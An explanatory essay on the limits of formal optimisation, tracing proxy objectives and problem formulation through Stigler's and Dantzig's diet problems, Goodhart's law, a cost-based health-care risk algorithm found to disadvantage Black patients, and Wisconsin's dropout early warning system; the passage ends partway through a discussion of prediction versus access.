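# The limits of formal optimisation for AI systems: objectives, proxies and the choice of problem

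## What an optimisation problem states and what it takes as given

Mathematical optimisation looks for the best option among many, once someone has written down a formula for what "best" means. Planners use it to route buses, and investors use it to divide money between assets. Machine learning also depends on it, since training a model usually means adjusting the numbers inside it until a formula for its errors, the loss, is as small as the computer can make it. A simple example is fitting a line to a cloud of points, where the computer picks the slope and height that give the smallest total of squared errors.

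Mathematics can find the option that a formula ranks highest, often with a proof. Calculation within the problem cannot settle whether the formula represents what people want, or whether the problem was worth solving. Whether some larger calculation could do so is a separate dispute. Both questions arise when a hospital system ranks patients, when a court scores defendants, and when a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval. They are easiest to see in an older and much smaller problem, finding the cheapest adequate diet.

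### A diet of two foods

Suppose a shop sells two foods, and an eater needs certain amounts of energy and protein each day.

| | One portion of food A | One portion of food B | Daily requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (units) | 2 | 1 | at least 8 |
| Protein (units) | 1 | 3 | at least 9 |
| Cost (dollars) | 1 | 2 | as low as possible |

The decision variables are the quantities the decision-maker can set, here the number of portions of A, written x, and the number of portions of B, written y. The objective function assigns each possible answer a number used to rank it. Here it is the cost, x + 2y, and lower is better. A constraint is a condition an answer must meet to be considered. In this problem, 2x + y must be at least 8 for energy, x + 3y must be at least 9 for protein, and neither x nor y can be negative. The optimum is the answer with the best value of the objective function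 among those that meet all the constraints.

The formulas contain no squares and no products of x and y, so this is a linear programming problem. On a graph, the permitted diets fill a region with straight edges, and when a cheapest diet exists, at least one lies at a corner. This region has three corners. Nine portions of A alone cost 9, eight portions of B alone cost 16, and the point where both requirements hold exactly, x = 3 and y = 2, costs 7. The cheapest diet is therefore three portions of A and two of B.

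A short proof also shows that no cheaper diet meets both requirements. Multiplying the energy condition by 0.2 and the protein condition by 0.6, and adding the results, gives x + 2y on the left-hand side, which is the cost, and 1.6 + 5.4 = 7 on the right. Any diet that meets both requirements therefore costs at least 7.

Those two multipliers have a meaning of their own. They are the shadow prices of the requirements: the amount by which the minimum cost rises when a requirement rises by one unit. Ask for 9 units of energy instead of 8, and the cheapest diet becomes 3.6 portions of A and 1.8 of B, at a cost of 7.20. Ask for 10 units of protein instead of 9, and the cost goes to 7.60. (The prices hold only over a range. Once the energy requirement passes 18, food B drops out of the diet and the price of energy changes.)

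The figure of 0.6 means that the ninth unit of protein costs 60 cents. Whether the eater should get that unit is a value judgement, a decision about what matters and how much, and the formal problem takes it as given. Solving the problem therefore gives no reason to think that 9 units is too many or too few.

### Stigler's estimate and the exact answer

The economist George Stigler worked on the full-size version of the problem during the Second World War. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) observed that investigators had recommended many low-cost diets, but that no one, so far as he knew, had determined the minimum cost of the nutrients they accepted as adequate. He took the nutrient requirements from their studies and looked only for the lowest cost of meeting them.

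Stigler had 77 foods, nine nutritional requirements and 1939 prices. He had no method for solving such a problem exactly, so he invented a shortcut, which produced a diet for an adult man at $39.93 a year. Collins's *The Stigler diet* gives the shopping list: 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk. At 1945 prices, pancake flour and pork liver replace the milk and the beans.

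The simplex method gave the exact answer in 1947, two years after Stigler's paper. George Dantzig, a mathematician who planned operations for the US air force, had proposed the method, which moves between neighbouring corners of the permitted region, never to a worse one, and stops when no neighbour is better. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes its first large test. That autumn, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards divided the columns of Stigler's data among nine clerks with desk calculators, who found the optimum, $39.69, after about 120 man-days. An IBM 701 computer needed 12 minutes for the same job in 1953, according to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), and by 2000 an ordinary PC needed less than a second.

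Stigler's diet cost 24 cents more than the optimum. *Applications of Stigler's Diet Problem* (Huiberts, 2026) compares his figure with the US Bureau of Home Economics' estimate of $78 to $104 for a bare minimal diet in 1939. The disagreement about what belonged in the problem therefore made a difference of at least $38, far more than the 24 cents to be gained by solving it exactly. Stigler's formulation has no term for taste or variety, for instance. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a standard teaching page, warns readers about this before they try an "optimal" menu.

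Stigler hinted that officials on public salaries had other reasons for recommending more expensive food. The remark caused offence, and when Dantzig asked a government home economist for nutritional data, she was friendly until she understood what he wanted it for, then quickly recited some references and sent him away. Huiberts suspects that the problem was political from the start. In a 1946 argument against the minimum wage, Stigler wrote that people want to end poverty in large part because it leads to undernourishment, and she concludes that he introduced the diet problem to support a policy he already preferred. The evidence for his motive is circumstantial, but a low estimate of what a diet costs could serve that argument, since an income looks more sufficient if it covers a $40 diet than if it fails to cover a $100 one.

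### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s, when Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with an IBM 701 computer, his doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig decided to use a linear programme to choose his meals. He put data on more than 500 foods onto punched cards and limited himself to under 1,500 calories a day. He no longer cared about saving money, so he needed a new objective function. He reasoned that the trouble with diets is hunger, so he chose to maximise the feeling of being full. Food tables don't list fullness, so he used the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it.

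This dry weight was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The goal is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. Dantzig's goal was to lose weight without going hungry.

Dantzig's first menu was a bit odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so every ounce counted towards fullness. He decided vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and spat it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor answered that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes a day, and by his account that is how upper bounds on variables came into linear programming.

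The computer's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and allowed him a couple of cupfuls. With bran capped, the computer returned almost the same menu, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran, apparently because the two foods have similar nutrients. Anne lost patience, borrowed some good ideas from the printouts and put him on a diet she devised herself, on which he lost 22 pounds.

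Dantzig published this story some forty years later and meant it to be funny, so he may have embellished the dialogue. One repair came from a decision about what counts as food, another from tasting brine, and the limit on bran from Anne Dantzig's common sense about digestion. The simplex method could not have supplied any of them, because each diet correctly solved the problem coded on the punched cards. The doctor's answer partly explains why the formulas left these restrictions out. Nutritionists had written their requirements for people, who already limit what they eat in many ways that the requirements didn't state.

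The absurd menus were useful in that each exposed a gap in the formulation overnight. Someone reading through a list of nutrients could easily have overlooked the salt. The work Dantzig did between runs is called problem formulation, which means turning a practical aim into variables, an objective function and constraints.

### The choices inside every formulation

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) follows this work from the first model to the final decision. It starts from the standard form of an optimisation problem: choose x to maximise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0. People have to specify x, f, gᵢ and hⱼ, then take measurements, compute a solution and act on it.

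The objective function f determines whose gains count and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a company board deciding how to spend its earnings. The board might put dividends first, but adding union members might lead it to spend more on pay. The paper also shows that optimising for a single admirable aim can produce a bad result, since a car company that truly put safety above everything else would make cars that never move.

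The choice of decision variable determines what can be decided and, less obviously, who decides it. An analyst who models a regulatory fine as a single dollar amount leaves out the officials and the deliberation that produce real fines. In Stigler's diet problem, the variables were quantities of food. Wages and food prices were taken as given, so no solution could include changing them.

A constraint protects a value by ruling out every answer that violates it, but the choice among the remaining answers depends only on the objective function. The optimum therefore tends to sit on the limit, which the people who wrote the constraint may not have intended. If a city requires a developer to include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable building will probably contain that number and no more. The two-food diet likewise supplies exactly the required 8 units of energy and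 9 of protein.

An optimal solution does sometimes exceed a required minimum. Suppose the eater refuses more than two portions of food A. The cheapest diet is then two portions of A and four of B, which costs 10 and supplies 14 units of protein when only 9 are required. The surplus is a by-product of getting enough energy, and the shadow price of protein falls to zero. This is consistent with the general point of Laufer and colleagues that a value placed in the constraints is met beyond its minimum only by accident. They compare two ways of running a city's transport. A private operator might maximise profit subject to a contractual level of service in poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency might maximise access subject to a budget. Both problems take account of access and money, but they can leave those neighbourhoods with very different services.

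Huiberts reports that in 1971 Sitansu Mittra of Penn State University began applying the diet problem to meals in Pennsylvania's prisons, and that by 1975 he described the project as fully operational and highly successful. According to a 2020 report she cites, a serious decline in American prison food began in the same decade, partly because of rigid central planning that supplied the required calories and nutrients and nothing more. Of the prisoners who answered the report's questionnaire, 94% said they could not eat enough to feel full. The timing does not show that linear programming caused the decline, but one would expect meals like these when cost is the objective and human need is the constraint.

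A minimum can also be used as an allowance. Huiberts describes Israeli defence documents from the blockade of Gaza containing a calculation of a food basket just sufficient to avert malnutrition, which was used to justify a figure of 106 trucks. Certain features lead her to think that the calculation was based on a variant of Stigler's programme, but she cannot confirm it. She contrasts all these cases with a United Nations committee's 1999 position that the right to adequate food is broader than a minimum package of calories and nutrients and includes, among other things, culturally acceptable food.

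An optimisation problem also takes its measurements as given, and Stigler openly acknowledged how uncertain these were. As Dantzig summarises him, he asked what anyone means by an apple, since vitamin C varies from 2.0 to 20.8 units per 100 grams with the variety, even before considering storage or cooking. Such errors do more damage in an optimisation than in an average, because an optimisation tends to select the options whose value has been overestimated. Laufer and colleagues quote the finance researcher Philippe Jorion, who says that portfolio optimisation systematically puts too much money into the assets with the largest estimation errors. One water content wrongly entered as zero would barely change the average across 500 foods, but it was enough to fill Dantzig's menu with vinegar.

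Many problems are too hard to solve exactly, so analysts approximate by solving an easier version, known as a relaxation, or by using an algorithm that guarantees an answer within some factor of the best. Laufer and colleagues accept both practices but object when someone calls the result optimal without stating the factor. Stigler avoided this error. His diet cost 0.6% more than the optimum, and although he could not prove how close he was, he claimed only that the cost could not fall by much.

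Finally, someone has to decide what to do with the answer, and "optimal" sounds like a recommendation. Laufer and colleagues point out that swapping "maximise" for "minimise" makes the worst strategy the optimal one. More generally, an analyst can make any decision the optimum of some problem, including one already made, by narrowing the permitted set enough. The case for acting on an optimum therefore has to rest on the formulation, and calling the decision "optimal" adds nothing to that case. Some formulations are still better than others. A diet problem with a salt limit, for example, is plainly better than one without.

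### Two aims at once

When two aims conflict, an analyst can calculate the whole trade-off instead of making one aim the objective and the other a constraint. For the eater who dislikes food A, the cheapest diet costs 7 dollars with three portions of A, 10 with two, 13 with one and 16 with none. These diets lie on a Pareto frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on one aim without losing on another. Linear programming can calculate the frontier and show that avoiding each portion of A adds 3 dollars to the cost, but the eater has to say how strongly they dislike A.

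Later versions of the diet problem give ordinary tastes a larger place. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (1979) made food preference the objective and turned the budget into a constraint. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) takes a similar approach in its Thrifty Food Plan, the model diet that determines the maximum benefit in SNAP, the country's main food-aid programme. According to Tufts University's *TFP Calculator User Guide* (2025), the algorithm looks for a diet as similar as possible to what a healthy-eating population already consumes, within limits on cost and nutrition. Practicality constraints also apply to items such as eggs, beans and lentils, and would presumably rule out the 285 pounds of navy beans in Stigler's diet.

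Tufts University (2025) plots the model's results with cost on one axis and distance from current diets on the other. A higher budget can buy a diet closer to the way people eat now. The 1999 and 2006 updates set the budget by leaving the inflation-adjusted benefit unchanged, so the model took as an input the size of the benefit it was meant to set. In 2021 USDA researchers concluded that the old cost limit was too low. The limit rose from $5.44 a day in the 2015 version of the plan to $6.83, and the re-evaluation raised benefits by 21% on average, according to Tufts University's *Thrifty Food Plan Calculator*.

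Anyone who disagrees with these choices can at least find them in the code and input data that USDA released with its *Thrifty Food Plan, 2021* (2021). Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) have used replicas of the official models and data to investigate which components drive the result.

### Goodhart's law

How much a proxy's flaws matter depends on optimisation pressure, or how hard a system searches for answers that score well. Using dry weight to choose between two ordinary dinners would have led to slightly odd meals, but a search over 500 foods in unlimited quantities returned two tonnes of vinegar. For some kinds of proxy, researchers have proved when searching harder begins to give worse results on the actual goal.

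People, unlike the vinegar Dantzig counted, change their behaviour because they are being measured. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once it becomes a target, and it comes from British monetary policy. Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for ending direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the breakdown to the new regime, under which banks competed so fiercely for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again.

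He also noticed that in most developed countries the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about auditing British universities.

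## Health-care costs used as a measure of medical need

A proxy can fail without anyone gaming it. In the 2010s, many American health systems chose patients for extra care with software that ranked people by their likely health-care costs. The rankings predicted costs well, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score from one widely used product.

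### From benefit to need to cost

High-risk care management gives patients with several serious illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, more primary-care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. It is expensive, so health systems want to give the few places to the people who will benefit most.

No database records which patients would benefit most from the programme. Identifying them would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without it. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, which may or may not be true. Databases don't record future need either, but insurance claims record spending, and sick people generally cost more. The developer therefore trained its model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its target, or label.

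The model used the previous year's claims, which gave age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developer left race out. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the system alerted the patient's primary-care doctor, who saw some background on the patient and considered whether the programme would help. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools like this to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

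### Comparing the scores with health

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores, insurance claims and medical records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, all insured.

The scores were close to calibrated for cost across Black and White patients. A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. This is one of several fairness criteria that can conflict. At the median score, Black patients went on to have average costs of $5,147 a year, and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

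Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, a standard measure in medical research. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar implied a 30% difference in mortality.

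The two comparisons are consistent because the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes that could affect even insured people, including transport, demands from work or children, distrust of the health system and doctors' behaviour. Simple averages would have hidden the shortfall, because Black patients in the sample cost more overall than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) but also had more chronic conditions (1.9 each against 1.2).

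### Why a better cost model would not have helped

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of treatment a year for a patient with good access to care, but only $2,000 for a patient who lives far from the clinic and can't easily take time off work.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Next year's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Beth | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
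| Carol | 6 | $2,000 | $12,000 |

The programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000. With a perfect forecast, Ann is admitted and Beth is not, although they are equally ill. Checking the forecast for errors would not reveal this problem, because there are none to find. A less accurate model might have admitted Beth by mistake, so improving its accuracy would make her exclusion more likely.

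If H is a patient's need and s is the spending that each unit of need produces, then cost is C = sH. Two patients with the same cost have needs in inverse proportion to their values of s, which is why Carol has six conditions and Ann has four. An accuracy test compares predictions with C and doesn't use H, so neither more data nor new test patients would reveal the gap in need. Comparing Ann's and Carol's conditions does reveal it, and Obermeyer and colleagues in effect made the same comparison with thousands of patients.

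*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, contrasts choosing the wrong target with a more familiar fault, measuring the right target less accurately for some groups. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the skin, and it performs worse on Black patients. Testing it against true blood oxygen exposes the problem, but no such routine check exposes a wrong target. A person has to say what the algorithm ought to predict, find a measure of that, and plot it against the scores separately for each group. Removing race from the inputs does not prevent the fault, because the cost model never used race and still predicted the difference in spending.

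### What happened with other targets

Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to the study's abstract. This figure comes from a simulation, not a new model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result shows the size of the disparity, but the simulation used information about race that the model did not have, so a hospital could not expect the same increase from changing the model's target alone.

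Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. For patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, the table shows their share of each outcome and the proportion who were Black.

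| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so accuracy on its own target can't be used to choose between them. But the choice matters, because the proportion of Black patients in the highest-risk group is nearly twice as high with one model as with another.

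The developer had respectable reasons for using cost. Care management is partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. Costs are also well measured and easy to obtain, whereas health has many dimensions and no agreed unit. Using cost was also normal practice. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

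These programmes save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital interested only in savings should therefore care more about avoidable costs than total costs. The total-cost model identified 18.7% of avoidable costs, less than the model trained to predict them and only slightly more than the chronic-conditions model, which identified 18.2%. Total cost is still a good target for drawing up next year's budget.

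Doctors had a say in enrolment, but they corrected the scores only slightly. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Filling the places at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a first experiment, and the researchers left changes to the product for "a future round of algorithm development". The results therefore apply to the software of the 2010s and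 may not hold for later versions.

### Every replacement is a proxy too

A chronic condition is counted only if a doctor diagnoses it, so poor access to care can hide illness as well as reduce spending. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues acknowledge this. If poor access affected Black patients more, the true gap in health was probably wider than the recorded 26%. They recommend comparing the scores with several measures. Diagnoses and blood tests have different weaknesses, so the case against the cost model is stronger because both showed the same pattern.

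Missing tests cause a related problem. One organisation wanted to find people with high blood sugar, and the usual approach would have treated anyone without a test result as healthy. The organisation instead trained a model only on patients who had taken the test, then applied it to everyone. It planned to send home-testing kits to untested people at high risk. In early results, these people came disproportionately from poorer neighbourhoods and minority groups.

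Statistical correction is another option. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) treats the severity of diabetes as a hidden quantity and a diagnosis as an event that occurs once severity passes a threshold, which depends on whether the patient has health insurance. With suitable thresholds, the model predicted diabetes risk better than ordinary regressions on diagnoses, which underestimated it. But diagnosis data alone can't determine the thresholds, so the analysts had to use outside knowledge. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which deals with biased data under the EU's AI Act, calls measurement bias inevitable.

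The right target also depends on the decision. Nearly every American emergency department sorts patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. Resource use varies with race and insurance, much as cost does. At one medical centre, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues asked emergency physicians and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, and turned the list into measurable diagnoses and test results. The index caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. Missed cases mattered most here, because briefly checking someone who turns out to be fine takes little time. In a care-management programme, wrongly selecting a patient matters more, because places are expensive and a patient who doesn't need one takes it from someone who does.

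### How a team settles on a target

The *Science* paper does not describe how the developer came to choose cost. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe such a choice in detail at another business. One of them worked for six months in 2017 on the data science team of an American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. A subsidiary, "CarCorp", sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a loan but had poor or short credit histories. CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, as the trade calls them, so that dealers would keep buying them.

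Staff disagreed about what quality meant, but all accepted that a good lead brought business to the dealer. They narrowed this to whether a particular dealer would finance the person's car, so the task became matching people to dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they couldn't do the matching without that information.

The teams turned to credit scores, which they knew mattered to dealers. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges whose boundaries differed between suppliers. The business analysts then offered a rule of thumb from the market, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. This made the ranges easier to reconcile, and the teams redefined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500. That was still too hard to predict, because many people fell in the range from 476 to 525,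 where the models did little better than chance. Free outside data didn't help, and the team decided against paying for data it couldn't try first. The project stopped two months later.

The goal changed a little each time the team chose something it might be able to predict with the data it had. Nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching version, but people with credit scores below 500 might never reach one under the credit-score version. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would have reproduced any prejudices dealers had shown in the past, and a credit threshold might have introduced dealers to customers they usually ignored. The staff never explicitly discussed the ethics of either version. This was one failed project, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the company. The project makes it easier to understand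 why cost was chosen in health care, because claims data contained a complete and predictable measure of it, while CarCorp had only fragmentary data.

### Since 2019

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, looked at what to do when cost is the only target available. They trained two models to predict future costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Selecting patients with the smaller model identified more people who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme, and also led to more Black patients being enrolled.

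The usual advice to give a model all the information available can fail when the model is trained on a proxy. Extra inputs generally improve predictions of the proxy, but some do so by capturing access to care instead of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in models linear in the extra input, adding that input worsens predictions of the true outcome if, among people alike on the other inputs, it rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. To apply this rule, an analyst needs data on the true outcome or an assumption about it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for the earlier step of choosing a target. Using records from only 1,024 patients, the method compares total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, so that a hospital could look for a biased target before building a full model. People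 must still propose the candidate targets.

On 25 October 2019, within days of the *Science* paper, two New York State agencies wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software under the name Impact Pro. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, they told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the researchers objected to using a forecast of cost to decide who needed care.

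In August 2022, California's attorney general asked hospitals and other health facilities for lists of their decision-making tools, including those for managing the health of whole populations, as the law firm Mintz's *California Attorney General Probes Bias in Health Care Algorithms* (2022) describes. A 2024 federal rule prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* explains that health organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply, but that changing priorities and a reorganisation of the federal health department (HHS) had made enforcement uncertain. In June 2026, HHS announced that a court had struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity, and that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

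A proposal from Brookings, a Washington think tank, would have regulators check whether an algorithm predicts its ideal target accurately and equitably. They could do this using the algorithm's scores, without seeing the vendor's code or regulating the inputs. For care management, they would first have to decide whether the ideal target was illness, avoidable hospital stays or the benefit a patient would get from the programme.

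## Dropout prediction: an accurate answer that may change little

Wisconsin's education department wanted more teenagers to finish high school on time, and its software predicted whether each of them would. It largely avoided the mistake of the health systems that ranked patients by cost, which were predicting the wrong thing. Wisconsin's predictions were fairly accurate, but it is much less clear that they helped anyone graduate, or that the state needed them to decide where to direct help.

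### How Wisconsin scored its students

An early warning system predicts which students are likely to drop out, so that schools can offer them tutoring, counselling or other help. By 2015, more than half of American public schools had one. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) ran its version, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 until October 2023. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates DEWS using nearly a decade of the state's data.

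Every year DEWS estimated the probability that each student in grades 5 to 8 would graduate within four years of entering high school. Its models used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income, race and school size. They were trained on data from the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes the state knew, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

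The software then added and subtracted a margin of about 0.03 from the predicted probability and compared the resulting range with a cutoff of 0.785. It labelled students high risk if their whole range was below the cutoff (a predicted probability below about 0.755), low risk if their whole range was above it, and moderate risk otherwise. DPI had chosen the cutoff to put a suitable number of students in each category, and about 11% were labelled high risk. DPI advised but did not require schools to attend to these students first.

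Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones. In a random pairing of a student who graduated on time with one who didn't, DEWS has about an 80% chance of having given the on-time graduate the better score. This figure is the AUC, and random guessing would give 50%.

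The predicted probabilities of graduating were too low, and because the error was larger for White students, it also affected the ranking. White students with a score of about 0.35 and non-White students with a score of about 0.6 both graduated around 80% of the time. A school working upwards from the lowest scores would have reached these White students first, although both groups were at equal risk and DPI had built DEWS partly to help disadvantaged students.

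### Whether the labels raised graduation rates

Comparing graduation rates over time can't show whether DEWS worked, because other things also change from year to year. Wisconsin had already withdrawn the system when its graduation rate reached a record 92% in 2024–25 (Wisconsin DPI, *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*). Comparing high-risk students with everyone else doesn't work either, because the high-risk students were already more likely to drop out.

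Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Students who narrowly get the high-risk label are nearly identical, on average, to those who narrowly miss it, so if graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label probably caused the jump. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, using only students within 0.01 of the cutoff, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

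Among 1,888 students near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so roughly 7,000 a year would get the high-risk label. If the 4.8-point estimate held for all of them, about 340 more students would graduate on time each year, but the interval runs from about 140 fewer to 830 more.

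The estimate also covers only part of what DEWS might have done. It measures the effect of moving a student near the cutoff up one level of priority, so it would miss help for students far below the cutoff and any change in how a school treated everybody. Perdomo and colleagues looked for wider effects with a separate test, and again could not rule out zero effect. An earlier randomised trial of early warning systems, in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

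One plausible explanation is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to use the labels to help students. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see the scores.

### Predicting from the school alone

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained two models on about 160,000 students and tested them on another 40,000. One model used all the available information, while the other used only information about a student's surroundings, such as the school's average maths score, its spending per student and the district's median income.

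Of the 11% of students whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-only model ranked as most at risk. The gap is small because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated along socioeconomic lines. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and over 90% of the students at those five schools qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Once a model includes information about the school, a student's own race, sex and test scores add little to its predictions.

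Whether the seven-point gap matters depends on how the help works. Perdomo and colleagues suppose that it raises anyone's chance of graduating by about 5 points, provided there is room for the increase. Both groups are far below 95%, so helping 1,000 students from either would produce about 50 more graduates. If the help instead works for one in eight of those who would otherwise not graduate on time, it would produce about 49 more graduates among the full model's 1,000 students, which include 390 such people, and about 40 among the school-only model's, which include 320. But the school-only model selects students with better attendance and test scores, who are closer to graduating and may respond more readily. The estimates of the label's effect are too noisy to show which group would benefit more.

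Targeting schools overlooks struggling students in good ones. But it allows for help that cannot be assigned using individual scores, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that had investigated DEWS, that school and district data offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". He and his co-authors caution against applying the result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

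### Helping more people or predicting better

A school with too few counsellors can try to choose more accurately which students to help, or it can hire another counsellor. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out which does more good.

Suppose an authority can help a share α of the population, and each person would gain some amount w from the help. The authority predicts everyone's gain and helps the people with the highest predictions. Let γ² be the share of the variance that the predictor explains, and let V(α, γ) be the resulting gain, averaged over the population. For equal small steps Δ, the prediction-access ratio is

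PAR = [V(α + Δ, γ) − V(α, γ)] / [V(α, γ + Δ) − V(α, γ)].

The ratio is the gain from helping slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. Extra places are the better buy if this ratio is larger than the cost of those places divided by the cost of the better predictions.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as graduation, Perdomo uses a probit model. Each person has a hidden, normally distributed score, and the help benefits them (w = 1) only if that score is above zero. Here γ² is the explained share of the variance in the hidden score. The informal version of his theorem gives

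PAR ≈ √(1 − γ²) / α^(1/(1 − γ²)).

If a predictor explains 20% of the variance and there are places for 10% of people, then 1 − γ² is 0.8 and the ratio is 0.894 / 0.1^1.25, or about 16.

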